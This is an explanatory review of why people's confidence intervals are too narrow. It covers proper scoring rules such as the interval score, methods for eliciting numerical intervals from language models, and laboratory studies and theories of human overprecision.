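# Why people's confidence intervals stay too narrow, and whether training on proper scoring rules fixes the same fault in AI models

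## Interval judgments and how they are scored

An interval judgment is a lower and an upper bound that someone gives for an unknown number, together with a probability that the true value lies between them. Psychologists often call it a confidence interval, although the confidence intervals in statistics textbooks are calculated from a sample of data. People usually make these intervals too narrow, and so do large language models.

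A stock question in this research is "How long is the Nile River?" Suppose a participant gives 4,000 to 6,000 kilometres as the range she is 90% sure contains the answer. The Nile is roughly 7,000 kilometres long, so her interval misses. The 90% is the interval's nominal level, the probability with which it is supposed to contain the true value. One miss doesn't show that her intervals are too narrow, because someone whose 90% intervals are the right width will still miss one time in ten.

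The main measure is coverage, the share of a set of intervals that contain the true values, and measuring it takes many questions. Popular quizzes often have ten. The one in *Why Does Anyone Listen to These Guys?*, a book chapter about experts, has questions ranging from Martin Luther King's age at death to the weight of an empty Boeing 747. A judge whose intervals each have a 90% chance of containing the true value will average nine hits out of ten, but she will get exactly eight about 19% of the time, so eight hits are weak evidence that her intervals are too narrow. If the questions are independent, her chance of getting five or fewer is only about 0.16%, or one in 600. *Yes, You Are (Maybe) Overconfident*, Messy Matters' write-up of an online quiz, treats a score that low as too unlikely for any of its readers to have got by bad luck. With 100 questions, such a judge's coverage would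 usually fall between 84% and 96%, and with 1,000 questions, between 88% and 92%.

When coverage stays below the nominal level over enough questions, the intervals are too narrow for what the judge knows, a fault called overprecision. Someone who knows nothing about African rivers can still reach 90% coverage by giving very wide ranges, so ignorance alone does not cause overprecision.

A single miss can still be expensive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an American manufacturer whose marketing staff projected sales of 23 to 35 units a day for a new factory. The company built a highly automated plant around that range, a worldwide recession pushed sales well below 23, and the losses were enormous. The article presents the case as an example of unjustified certainty, which it may be, but a recession on that scale could also be the rare event that a sound interval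 leaves out. Only a record of the staff's other projections could settle which it was.

In everyday use, "overconfidence" covers three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes. A student who thinks she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, when she got three, has overestimated her performance. If she believes she came top of the class when half the class did better, she has ranked herself too highly, which the paper calls overplacement. Overprecision is excessive certainty about what the true value is, and it can occur even when people underestimate their performance and rank. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) gives the example of someone who is sure that he scored below 60% on an exam and finished last, when he got 75% and finished around the class average.

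Many experiments ask people to pick one of two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and to say how likely they are to be right. Moore and Healy point out that excessive confidence in this format is both overestimation and overprecision, and that the two can't be separated. Researchers who want to study overprecision therefore typically ask for an interval around a number.

### Calibration and sharpness

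A judge is calibrated when coverage matches the nominal level, but useless intervals can also achieve good coverage. For example, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) observe in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting by language models, that a forecaster who always answers "minus infinity to plus infinity" has perfect coverage. That 100% coverage overshoots a 90% target, but a judge could hit the target by giving infinite ranges on nine questions and an absurd range that is sure to miss on the tenth.

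Scoring has to reward narrow intervals, and their narrowness is usually called sharpness. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat the goal of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated. Measuring sharpness requires only the forecasts, but checking calibration also requires the outcomes.

In theory, a judge's interval is part of a fuller description of her beliefs called a probability distribution, which gives every possible range of values a probability, with the total equal to one. A quantile is the value below which a given share of that probability lies. A judge might think there is a 5% chance that the Nile is shorter than 5,000 kilometres, a 50% chance that it is shorter than 6,500, and a 95% chance that it is shorter than 9,000. Those lengths are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Her central 90% interval runs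 from 5,000 to 9,000 kilometres, the 5% and 95% quantiles, and leaves 5% of the probability outside it at each end.

Some experiments ask for the quantiles one at a time. Prims and Moore showed participants irregular shapes and asked for an area that the true one had only a 5% chance of falling at or below. In *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran asked each of 103 Pittsburgh residents for both a 90% range for the city's temperature a month ahead and two separate bounds, each of which they were 95% sure the temperature would not cross. For a central interval the two requests are equivalent, but people may answer them differently.

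### Scoring an interval

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A simple example is the Brier score for yes-or-no events, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25, so she does best by reporting her belief. If the score were the absolute difference instead of the squared one, her expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

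The interval score does for a pair of bounds what the Brier score does for a single probability. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many researchers call it the Winkler score. For a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u* it is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval.

The distance is zero if the truth lies inside the interval. Here α is the probability that the interval leaves out, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1 and a multiplier of 20. This multiplier makes the 5% and 95% quantiles the best bounds to give. Lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery wrote the same formula with a minus sign, as a reward to maximise, but most of the more recent literature treats scores as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

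One QuantSightBench question asked for the world's silver supply deficit in 2025, and the answer was 117.6 million ounces. Suppose one forecaster said 90 to 150. Her interval contains the answer, so her score is its width, 60. Another forecaster said 120 to 140, which is narrower but misses by 2.4. His score is the width plus 20 times the miss, or 20 + 20 × 2.4 = 68. Lower scores are better, so he did slightly worse than she did, because the miss added 48 points and the narrower interval removed only 40. If he had said 130 to 150, which has the same width but misses by 12.4, his score would have been 20 + 20 × 12.4 = 268. Measured by coverage alone, his two misses would be equally bad.

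These scores are in millions of ounces, so they can't be meaningfully averaged with scores in dollars or deaths. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the answer before applying the formula. This works for any positive quantity and makes the score depend on ratios. On that scale, the forecaster whose interval contained the answer scores about 0.51, and the one whose interval narrowly missed it scores about 0.56.

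A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows why coverage and average width, even reported together, cannot replace the score. They generated a series of numbers in which the spread of the next value depends on the current one, and compared three methods of setting a 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. The first used the true quantiles given the current value. The second ignored the current value and gave the same interval every time. The third had the smallest average width that still gave 95% coverage.

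| Recipe | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The last recipe looks best on coverage and width because its intervals shrink to a single point exactly when the next value is most uncertain, even though they then miss that value. The interval score ranks the true quantiles above this recipe.

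Two related scores are common in work on AI models. Pinball loss is the proper score for a single quantile. For the 5% quantile, the penalty is 0.05 for each unit by which the truth lies above the stated value and 0.95 for each unit below. The interval score for a 90% interval is 20 times the sum of the pinball losses of its two bounds. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, scores a whole distribution by adding up, over every possible threshold, the Brier score for the forecast probability that the number is at or below that threshold. For a forecast that consists of one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

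### How a language model gives an interval

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. Some models write "23" as "2" and then "3". If "2" has a probability of 0.4, and "3" has a probability of 0.25 after "2", then the digits "23" have a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses this calculation. When numbers can differ in length, the product must also include the probability that the model stops after the last digit, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) explains. Otherwise, the probability of "23" would include the probability of "230". *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan,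 Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed number of digits, so the products for all possible numerals add up to one. For a fixed prompt, then, a model already has a probability distribution over numbers, whether or not anyone asks it for an interval.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to get an interval from a language model. Its questions are of the kind "how many pennies would it take to cover the state of Pennsylvania?", and the answers are powers of ten (13 means 10 to the 13th). The simplest way is to ask the model to state a lower and an upper bound at a given confidence level. Researchers can also use the model's token probabilities. Epstein and colleagues added up the probabilities of whole-number answers, starting with the most probable, until the total passed the target level, then used the lowest and highest of those numbers as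 the bounds. The third way is to ask the model the same question many times and take quantiles of its answers.

Each method has practical limits. A stated interval is easy to get from any chatbot. Token probabilities require access that companies often withhold, and only one of the three commercial models in the main comparison by Epstein and colleagues provided enough of them. They are also harder to use when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because the probabilities of the final digits depend on that reasoning. Ansari found that one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, began its reply with a reasoning marker 99.97% of the time, which left practically no probability for a bare number at that point. Repeated sampling avoids this problem but multiplies the computation required. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*,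 tried to avoid that extra computation by training a small network to predict the quantiles of a model's answers from its internal activations, though this remains experimental.

The three sources may not agree. Token probabilities and repeated samples show what the model is likely to write, which may not be a good guide to what is true. Ansari asked models for a random whole number between 1 and 30, a question with no right answer. One of Google's Gemma models, given the start of its reply, put essentially all its probability on 17. Researchers also haven't settled which source to trust. On the simpler problem of how confident a model should be in a single answer, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another that favoured token probabilities on less common questions, and a third that favoured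 agreement among samples.

Developers can also try to change a model's intervals through further training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers and adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model produces itself and adjusts the parameters to make the better-scoring ones more probable. If the score is proper, as the interval score and CRPS are, the model should in principle score best by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

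The remaining questions are what makes people's intervals too narrow, whether the same causes produce this fault in language models, and how much of the fault goes away when developers train a model against a proper scoring rule.

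## Laboratory measurements of how narrow people's intervals are

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa circulated a draft about an experiment on students taking courses at Harvard Business School. It was not published until 1982, but it became one of the most cited works in the field. The students were familiar with probabilities because they had learned the basics of decision analysis, a formal method for making choices under uncertainty. Each student estimated ten unknown numbers, such as the proportion of the group that preferred bourbon to Scotch, giving 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and two outer bounds for each.

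Alpert and Raiffa worded the request for the outer bounds in four ways:

| Outer bounds requested | Intervals | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 99% quantiles | 880 | 98% | 54% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles | 500 | 99.8% | 60% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 700 | 100%, taken literally | 53% |
| "Astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values | 700 | None given | 62% |

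An interval from the 1% to the 99% quantile should miss one time in fifty, but the students' intervals missed almost half the time. If a student's beliefs follow a normal distribution, her 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles should be about a third further apart than her 1% and 99% quantiles. Yet the group that gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles had coverage only six percentage points higher. Students who gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible did no better than those who gave the 1% and 99% quantiles.

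The inner quantiles were also too close together. In two further groups, before any training, only 33% of the true answers fell between the 25% and 75% quantiles, instead of 50%, and 61% fell between the 1% and 99% quantiles, instead of 98%. If the misses followed a bell curve, the inner intervals were about 63% as wide as they needed to be, and the outer ones about 37%. Alpert and Raiffa also fitted a smooth curve through a few students' three inner quantiles and used the ends of the curve in place of the students' own outer bounds. The fitted bounds missed just as often, so difficulty imagining extreme quantiles wasn't the only cause.

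Later experiments mostly produced similar numbers. People's 98% intervals typically miss the answer 20% to 45% of the time, and according to Moore and Healy's summary of the research, 90% intervals contain it less than half the time.

### Were the questions unfair?

Experimenters who write their own quizzes may favour questions with surprising answers. For example, many people would say that New York is further north than Rome, but Rome is further north. A quiz full of such questions makes sensible people look overconfident, because knowledge that is usually reliable misleads them. Comparing hard questions with easy ones can also mislead researchers, for a statistical reason. Confidence never tracks accuracy perfectly, so if a researcher sorts questions by how many people got them right, people will tend to look overconfident on the hardest group even if they have no general bias.

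*Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) reports three experiments that used randomly sampled questions and were designed to separate these statistical effects from real ones. Participants showed little bias on two-choice questions, but their 90% intervals contained the true answer less than 45% of the time. Assuming a bell curve, intervals that contain the answer 45% of the time are a little over a third as wide as they should be.

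Choosing questions at random therefore removes most of the overconfidence from two-choice questions but little of it from intervals. Unfair questions may have made some early figures worse, but they can't be the main reason intervals are too narrow.

### One range or two bounds

Two of those researchers, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, later studied intervals alone in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004). They asked questions such as "In what year was the first flight of a hot air balloon?" In their first experiment, 32 students gave 80% intervals, and 48% of these contained the answer.

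That average hides a large effect of wording. When Soll and Klayman asked students for a single range that they were 80% sure contained the answer, coverage was 39%, 41 points below the nominal level. When they asked for the lower and upper bounds in separate questions, coverage was 57%, a shortfall of 23 points. The two requests are equivalent in theory, and students had the same sort of knowledge in both cases, so at least 18 points of the single-range shortfall must come from how they turned that knowledge into bounds. The comparison does not show where in that process they went wrong, and the other 23 points could have a different cause.

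Soll and Klayman tested whether the intervals were too narrow because the students didn't know what range of values was plausible. They supplied objective cues about the items and the range of values in the population the items came from, but the intervals were still too narrow. Thomas Brown had reported a starker example in 1973. His 31 participants answered 14 questions, each accompanied by extensive historical data. To predict the consumer price index for December 1970, for example, they had its value for every quarter from March 1962 to June 1970. Their 98% intervals still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would never have missed if they had used the lowest and highest figures in the data as their interval.

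In Soll and Klayman's second experiment, 30 MBA students gave a low, a middle and a high quantile for each quantity. The share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 49% to 83% across subject areas, and in two areas the intervals were too wide. Men and women also differed substantially in how much too narrow their intervals were.

Gordon Pitz had already found differences between topics in 1974. He asked people to divide the possible values of a quantity into three equally likely parts, so the middle part should have contained the answer a third of the time. It did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings, and 47% for the ages of famous people, so the ranges for ages were too wide. Pitz had expected his participants to know most about ages and least about populations.

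People also find it relatively easy to set bounds on quantities that describe their own group. Two of the ten quantities in Alpert and Raiffa's first experiment were proportions of the students themselves, like the one about bourbon. The outer bounds missed 17% of the time on those two, far less often than on the full set. When Judith Selvidge built an experiment entirely from such questions in 1975, 98% intervals missed only 10% of the time. Students have plenty of experience of other students, and a proportion must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how far off anyone can be.

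A single figure for human overprecision is therefore misleading, because the same kind of participant can give intervals that cover 39% of the answers or slightly more than 80%, depending on the questions and how the intervals are requested. When the intervals are wrong, though, they are usually too narrow.

### Estimating the width people needed

Low coverage shows that something is wrong with a set of intervals, but not how much wider they should have been. Coverage can also fall below the nominal level when widths vary at random around the right average, so Soll and Klayman needed a way to measure width directly.

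Their method compares the average error implied by a judge's bounds, taken at face value, with the average error of her best estimates. Suppose a judge answers a set of history questions with 80% intervals that are all 40 years wide. If her beliefs follow a bell curve around the middle of each interval, bounds 20 years to either side imply that she expects to be off by about 12.5 years on average. If the true dates turn out to lie 25 years from her midpoints on average, the ratio is one half, and her intervals should have been twice as wide, or 80 years.

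The method doesn't penalise a judge for knowing very little, as long as her intervals are wide enough to match her large misses. It depends on an assumption about the shape of her beliefs, because two bounds alone don't determine an average miss. A few very large misses can also dominate the observed average and make her other intervals look worse than they are.

By this measure, random variation in width explained part of the shortfall in coverage, but the main cause was that intervals were systematically too narrow. In the worst cases they were 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, 80% intervals that narrow would contain the answer 39% of the time, the same rate as in the first experiment when people were asked for a single range.

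In several of the early experiments, participants gave wider intervals on questions where their middle estimate was further from the truth. They had some sense of which questions they knew less about, but they underestimated how far off they were likely to be.

### Asking for a different level of confidence

If a person's uncertainty about a quantity follows a bell curve, their 90% interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as their 50% interval, and their 98% interval about 3.4 times as wide. People who understand the request should therefore give noticeably wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level.

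In the five experiments reported in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005), people gave intervals of roughly the same width whether the requested confidence level was high or low, and whether it was expressed in numbers or in words. Overconfidence was therefore severe for 90% intervals and milder for 50% intervals. It was also milder when participants chose their own range and no confidence level was specified. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, a later paper on interval formats, cites Budescu and Du (2007) as further evidence that the requested level influences the size of the error.

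Teigen and Jørgensen also found that people are less than 90% sure of their own 90% intervals. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013) recounts that a participant might give a 90% range for the population of Spain, then later put the chance that it contained the true figure at around 50%, or in some cases lower. Such a participant failed to produce the interval requested, but was not 90% sure of the range. Part of the gap between 90% and the observed coverage therefore comes from people translating their beliefs into bounds poorly. The rest looks like overconfidence, because coverage was lower than even the participants' revised estimates.

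At low confidence levels, people seem to make the opposite mistake. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that the range between their 25% and 75% quantiles captured half of the probability. Most of those who checked narrowed the range, which suggests that they had thought it more than 50% likely to contain the answer. This made their calibration worse, and only 25% of the answers fell inside. Pitz had six participants choose among bets on three parts they considered equally likely, and they strongly preferred to bet on the middle one. Although Pitz's group was very small, both results are what one would expect if people have a single idea of a reasonable range and give something close to it whatever level is requested. They would then think the range more than 33% or 50% likely to contain the answer, but less than 90% likely.

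An experiment by Rinne and Mazzocco suggests that people misjudge how probability depends on width even when they don't have to produce an interval themselves. They told 200 students about rainfall in fictitious towns. In one example, annual rainfall averaged 30 inches and had a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of that average. The students then estimated the chance that it would be within 3, 6 or 9 inches of the average. On a bell curve, the chance of being within 6 inches is about 68%. Each student did this for four towns, with intervals of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. Students were more likely to answer as if rainfall were more spread out than it was, or as if every amount in the range were equally likely, after reading a 90% or 95% interval than after reading a 75% interval.

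Someone who treats every value as equally likely will widen an interval in proportion to the probability it should contain. She would make a 90% interval 1.8 times as wide as a 50% interval, when a bell curve requires 2.4 times. This could explain some of the shortfall at high confidence levels, but not widths that hardly change.

Teigen and Jørgensen got wider intervals when they asked for "improbable" upper and lower values, so that participants had to think about what to exclude. They also got wider intervals when they asked separately what the number was more than and what it was less than. In that experiment, one group gave both bounds, a second gave only the lower bound, and a third gave only the upper. The bounds from the second and third groups were further apart than those from the first. This agrees with Soll and Klayman's result and extends it slightly, because the people who set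 one bound never had to set the other.

### Age

Prims and Moore tested whether people learn from a lifetime of being wrong in five studies with a total of about 1,900 participants, aged 18 to 94. Participants guessed the weights of ten people from photographs, then estimated how well a randomly chosen participant had done by giving a probability for each score from zero to ten. A participant who concentrated these probabilities on fewer scores had a more precise belief.

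Older people gave somewhat more precise distributions. Across the first four studies, the correlation between age and precision was 0.11, so age accounts for about 1% of the variation in precision. In the fifth study, of alumni of a business school in Berkeley, the correlation was 0.14, and it barely changed when Prims and Moore controlled for scores on a short intelligence test. The studies compared people of different ages at one time, so they can't separate the effect of growing older from differences between generations.

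The effect also disappeared in the last three studies when the same participants gave 5% and 95% quantiles for the area of an irregular shape. Neither the width nor the coverage of these intervals varied with age. A 2008 study by Hansson and colleagues had found that older people's intervals were more overprecise. The evidence on age is therefore mixed, but none of it suggests that general life experience makes intervals wider.

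Coverage of the 90% intervals for shapes was only 20%, 39% and 29% in the three studies. But each participant judged only one shape. If a shape happens to look smaller than it is, nearly everybody will miss in the same direction, so a thousand people's answers to one question are weaker evidence of overprecision than ten people's answers to a hundred questions. In the fourth study, where coverage was 39%, Prims and Moore had also warned participants against setting overly large ranges, which may have lowered coverage.

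In the later studies, participants were on average less certain than the facts warranted when they spread probabilities over other people's scores. A few minutes later, they gave bounds for a shape that were on average much too narrow. The tasks differed in subject as well as format, so format may not explain the whole difference, but participants plainly did not bring a fixed amount of excess certainty to every question.

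### When a prize depends on the interval

In an early study, Pickhardt and Wallace (1974) made course credit depend on the quality of the estimates for some students but not for others, and about the same number of answers fell outside the outer bounds in both groups. This gives little support to the idea that people's intervals are too narrow because quiz participants have little to lose and don't try very hard.

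In Prims and Moore's second study, participants estimated the percentage of black dots in a picture, and accurate quantiles improved their chances of winning one of three $50 prizes. Many gave absurdly wide intervals. Prims and Moore had planned to use a proper scoring rule, which penalizes width, but they believe participants assumed they would be paid for every interval that contained the answer. In the next study they did not pay participants for the shape task, and 20% of the intervals contained the answer.

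According to a comment on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a LessWrong post about the interval experiments, people give wide intervals when rewarded for including the true answer and tight ones when rewarded for narrowness. The interval score balances the two goals, but it can only guide participants who understand it. Very wide intervals from people trying to win a prize, and very narrow ones from people with nothing at stake, may be poor evidence of what they believe.

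In an experiment cited by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken in *Better Sure than Safe?*, Connolly and Dean had student programmers predict how much effort their assignments would take, which is closer to ordinary life than answering questions about hot air balloons. The students' 98% intervals contained the actual effort only 60% of the time, similar to Alpert and Raiffa's results. The assignments took less than a week, and Jørgensen and colleagues caution that intervals for projects of a more realistic size might be better.

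## Theories of why people's intervals are too narrow, and the tests of them

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for narrow intervals, and more than one could be right. They all predict low coverage, so observing it does little to separate them. Three other findings are more useful for telling them apart: people give wider intervals when they set the two bounds separately, they often give about the same width whatever confidence level the researcher requests, and they doubt their own intervals when someone asks about them afterwards.

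### Random error in setting the bounds

Coverage can be too low even if people don't tend to make intervals too narrow. Suppose a judge knows how uncertain she is but sets her bounds carelessly, so her intervals are too narrow about as often as they are too wide, and by the same amount. They will still miss the true value more often than they should.

Soll and Klayman use a question about a date connected with Charles Darwin to show how random errors lower coverage, the share of intervals that contain the right answer. If a judge's 80% interval should be 40 years wide, making it ten years too narrow lowers its chance of containing the date to 66%, while making it ten years too wide raises the chance to only 89%. A judge who makes both errors equally often therefore has coverage of just under 78%. The loss is bigger than the gain because years near the middle of a bell curve are more probable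 than years further out. Shifting an interval of the right width by ten years in either direction does more damage, lowering the chance to about 71%.

Errors of this size lower coverage by only a few percentage points, but coverage in Soll and Klayman's first experiment was 39% when students gave a single range. Even if half of the intervals shrank to nothing and the other half doubled to 80 years, coverage would be just under 50%. Random error also can't explain why intervals were systematically too narrow on their direct measure of width, or why single ranges are narrower than pairs of separate bounds.

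### Small samples from memory

Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson, in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), explain narrow intervals with a naive sampling model. In this model, people accurately describe the few examples they remember but wrongly assume that those examples show how much the whole population varies.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, use Burma's population as an example. In their account, someone who doesn't know the figure starts from a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia, and recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries, say four. In interval production, the researcher asks her for an interval. She uses the 25% and 75% quantiles of those four figures for a 50% interval, and the smallest and largest for a 100% interval. In interval evaluation, the researcher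 gives her the bounds and asks for the probability that Burma's population lies between them. She answers with the share of her recalled figures that lie between the bounds, so if one of the four does, she answers 25%.

Both tasks use the same kind of memories, but only production has a strong bias. The share of a random sample that falls inside a fixed interval is right on average, even when the sample is tiny. The range of a tiny sample is nearly always too narrow, and a short argument shows by how much. Imagine drawing *n* + 1 figures at random from one population. The judge remembers *n* of them, and the last is the one she has to estimate. It is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, and it falls outside the range of the others only if it is the smallest or the largest of all, which has a probability of 2/(*n* + 1). The probability that it falls inside is therefore

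(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

If a judge remembers three cases, their range has a 50% chance of containing the answer. The chance is 67% with five cases and 75% with seven. A judge would need 19 cases to reach 90%, and 99 to reach 98%. When Alpert and Raiffa asked people for the lowest and highest possible values, the ranges contained the answer 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected with three cases.

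Intervals at lower confidence levels are also too narrow. If a judge has four cases from a bell curve, her 50% interval would contain 39% of the population even if her sample had the right average, because small samples understate the spread. The average is usually off as well, and Hansson and colleagues calculate that this lowers the figure to 34%.

They tested the model in a simulation with United Nations population figures for 188 countries. Their program picked a target country, drew between three and seven others from the same continent, and used them to build 50%, 75% and 100% intervals for the target's population. With three countries, the 100% intervals contained the right answer only half the time. The program then drew a new set of countries to estimate the probability that each interval contained the right answer. These estimates were close to the actual coverage, but moderately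 too high for the 100% intervals, because the new set could include the countries that had set the bounds but never the target country.

In an experiment with the same structure, twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, and another twenty each evaluated the intervals of one student in the first group. The producers were significantly more overconfident than the evaluators. When the evaluators then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group, so the earlier difference did not arise simply because they were more careful people.

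The evaluators were still overconfident by about ten percentage points on average, although the model predicts almost no overconfidence for them. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have recalled some of the same countries. If most people think of China and India first, the evaluator's sample isn't independent of the producer's. If the samples were identical, the model would predict no difference between the tasks. The model could also explain why people doubt their own intervals, if they recall some new cases when a researcher asks them to reconsider.

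#### Does more knowledge help?

In 2003 Hansson and colleagues thought their model fitted the observation that experts are often better calibrated, since experts presumably have more cases to draw on. Their next study, *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2004), complicated this explanation. Its 26 participants learned the made-up incomes of 136 companies, half of them over two rounds of training with feedback and half over four. The group with four rounds gave significantly more correct point estimates, but its intervals were no better calibrated. The model fitted both groups best with a sample size of five.

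Hansson and colleagues suggest that working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, sets the size of the sample. On this account, someone who has seen a company's figures four times knows more but still thinks of only about five companies when setting her bounds. With 13 people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Interval widths also differed between the groups, which the model did not predict.

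Better evidence for the memory limit comes from single guesses. In *Naïve Point Estimation*, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin tested whether people build up a summary of everything they have seen or recall a few cases when asked, limited by a short-term memory that holds roughly two to six. Four experiments favoured recalling a few cases. Some of the distributions had two clusters of values with a gap between them, and participants sometimes guessed values that they knew, when questioned, were the least likely. Averaging a few remembered cases could explain this, because the average of low and high values can fall in the gap.

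In *Man as a naive intuitive statistician*, a report on the wider research project, Juslin adds that the model correctly predicted how overconfidence varies with working memory capacity and age. The age result is less secure, since Prims and Moore found no link between age and the width of people's intervals.

The model is weakest at explaining how interval width changes with the requested confidence level. Under the model, a judge who remembers five values from a bell curve should give a 90% interval about twice as wide as her 50% interval. The students in the 2003 experiment did give wider intervals at higher levels, but each of them answered at all three levels, which may have prompted them to vary the widths. Software developers who estimated how long tasks would take gave equally wide intervals whether Teigen and Jørgensen asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence, according to *Dimensions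 of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty. Brown's 1973 results are also hard to explain with the model, because the participants gave intervals that were far too narrow even though they had the data on paper and didn't need to remember anything.

Newer theories keep the small sample but change what it contains. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) propose that people generate a few possible answers from their beliefs instead of recalling similar cases. This extends the idea to tasks such as guessing the number of dots in a picture, where people have no similar cases to recall. In their example, someone thinks of five numbers, puts them in order, and uses the second and fourth as a 60% interval, because three of the five lie on or between those bounds. By the same ranking argument as before, a new independent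 draw would fall between them only two times in six, or 33%. Zhu and colleagues also assume that each number a person thinks of resembles the one before, which would tend to make a short run of numbers even less varied. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating such models, still models people as stopping after a fixed number of samples when they give an interval.

### Overlooking the ways one could be wrong

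In *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, Don Moore (2022) offers a more general explanation. He argues that people are too certain because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. A judge estimating the weight of a Boeing 747 might have the wrong aircraft in mind, mistake a figure in pounds for one in kilograms, or forget the fuel. When there are many such possibilities, it is hard to think of them all, and she doesn't widen her interval to allow for the ones she misses.

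Moore argues that this explains why the format of a question matters so much. A format that shows people other possible answers, such as a list of ranges to which they must assign probabilities, should make those answers harder to overlook. He also applies the theory to AI agents. A theory this broad can come close to restating the problem, since anyone whose intervals are too narrow has, in some sense, failed to allow for being wrong. The theory becomes testable when it predicts that reminding people of their ignorance will change their answers.

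Asking people to look for reasons why their first answer might be wrong had little effect on their intervals. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* tested this instruction, called "consider the opposite", among other methods for making a second estimate. Participants gave 90% intervals with both estimates. On average, the intervals contained the true value 30% to 34% of the time on the first attempt, depending on the condition, and 31% to 35% on the second. Either people failed to think of the ways they were wrong, or they thought of them and didn't widen their intervals.

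Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), including Moore, tried to find out which in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. They asked questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. The answer is uncertain because commuting times vary from person to person (aleatory uncertainty) and because the judge doesn't know exactly how they vary (epistemic uncertainty). A judge with perfect census data could report the true distribution, but everyone else should spread their probabilities more widely because they might be wrong about the typical commute.

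The first experiment had 594 participants, who set sliders to show how likely each range of values was. Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated each answer was, on a scale where 0 means equal probability for every range and 1 means all the probability in one range. The true distributions averaged 0.40, and the participants' distributions averaged 0.44. Participants favoured the wrong ranges often enough that they needed an average of about 0.24 to be calibrated. They had a good idea of how much the world varies but made no allowance for their own ignorance, so their confidence was about ten percentage points higher than their accuracy.

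Some participants also learned the true median for each question, which made their answers more accurate. If people allowed for their ignorance, those without the median would have given more spread-out answers, but the two groups' answers were almost equally concentrated. In a second experiment, some participants learned the most common category for three questions but not for the next three. Even this obvious loss of information had no measurable effect on how widely they spread their probabilities.

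The results so far suggest neglect, but the third experiment makes that explanation less certain. Soll and colleagues asked one group to choose the most common of five categories and estimate the chance that a random person belonged to it. They asked another group what share of people belonged to the most common category, whichever it was. Suppose a judge thinks the biggest category holds 40% of people, is 70% sure which one it is, and expects her choice to hold 20% if she is wrong. She should answer 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34% to the first question and 40% to the second. The first answer should always be lower, unless the judge is certain which category is biggest.

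The first group's average answer was 41% and the second's was 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common category held 41% of people on average, so the second group was nearly right. The categories that the first group chose held only 28%, so that group was overconfident by 13 points.

Soll and colleagues also asked some participants how confident they were of picking the right category. Those who were "not at all confident" correctly gave lower answers to the first question than to the second, by about 14 points. But the "extremely confident" gave answers about 15 points higher to the first question, which can't be right, because the category someone picks can't hold more people than the biggest one. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average their sense of how varied the world is and their sense of how much they know, so feeling knowledgeable raises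 their probabilities when it shouldn't.

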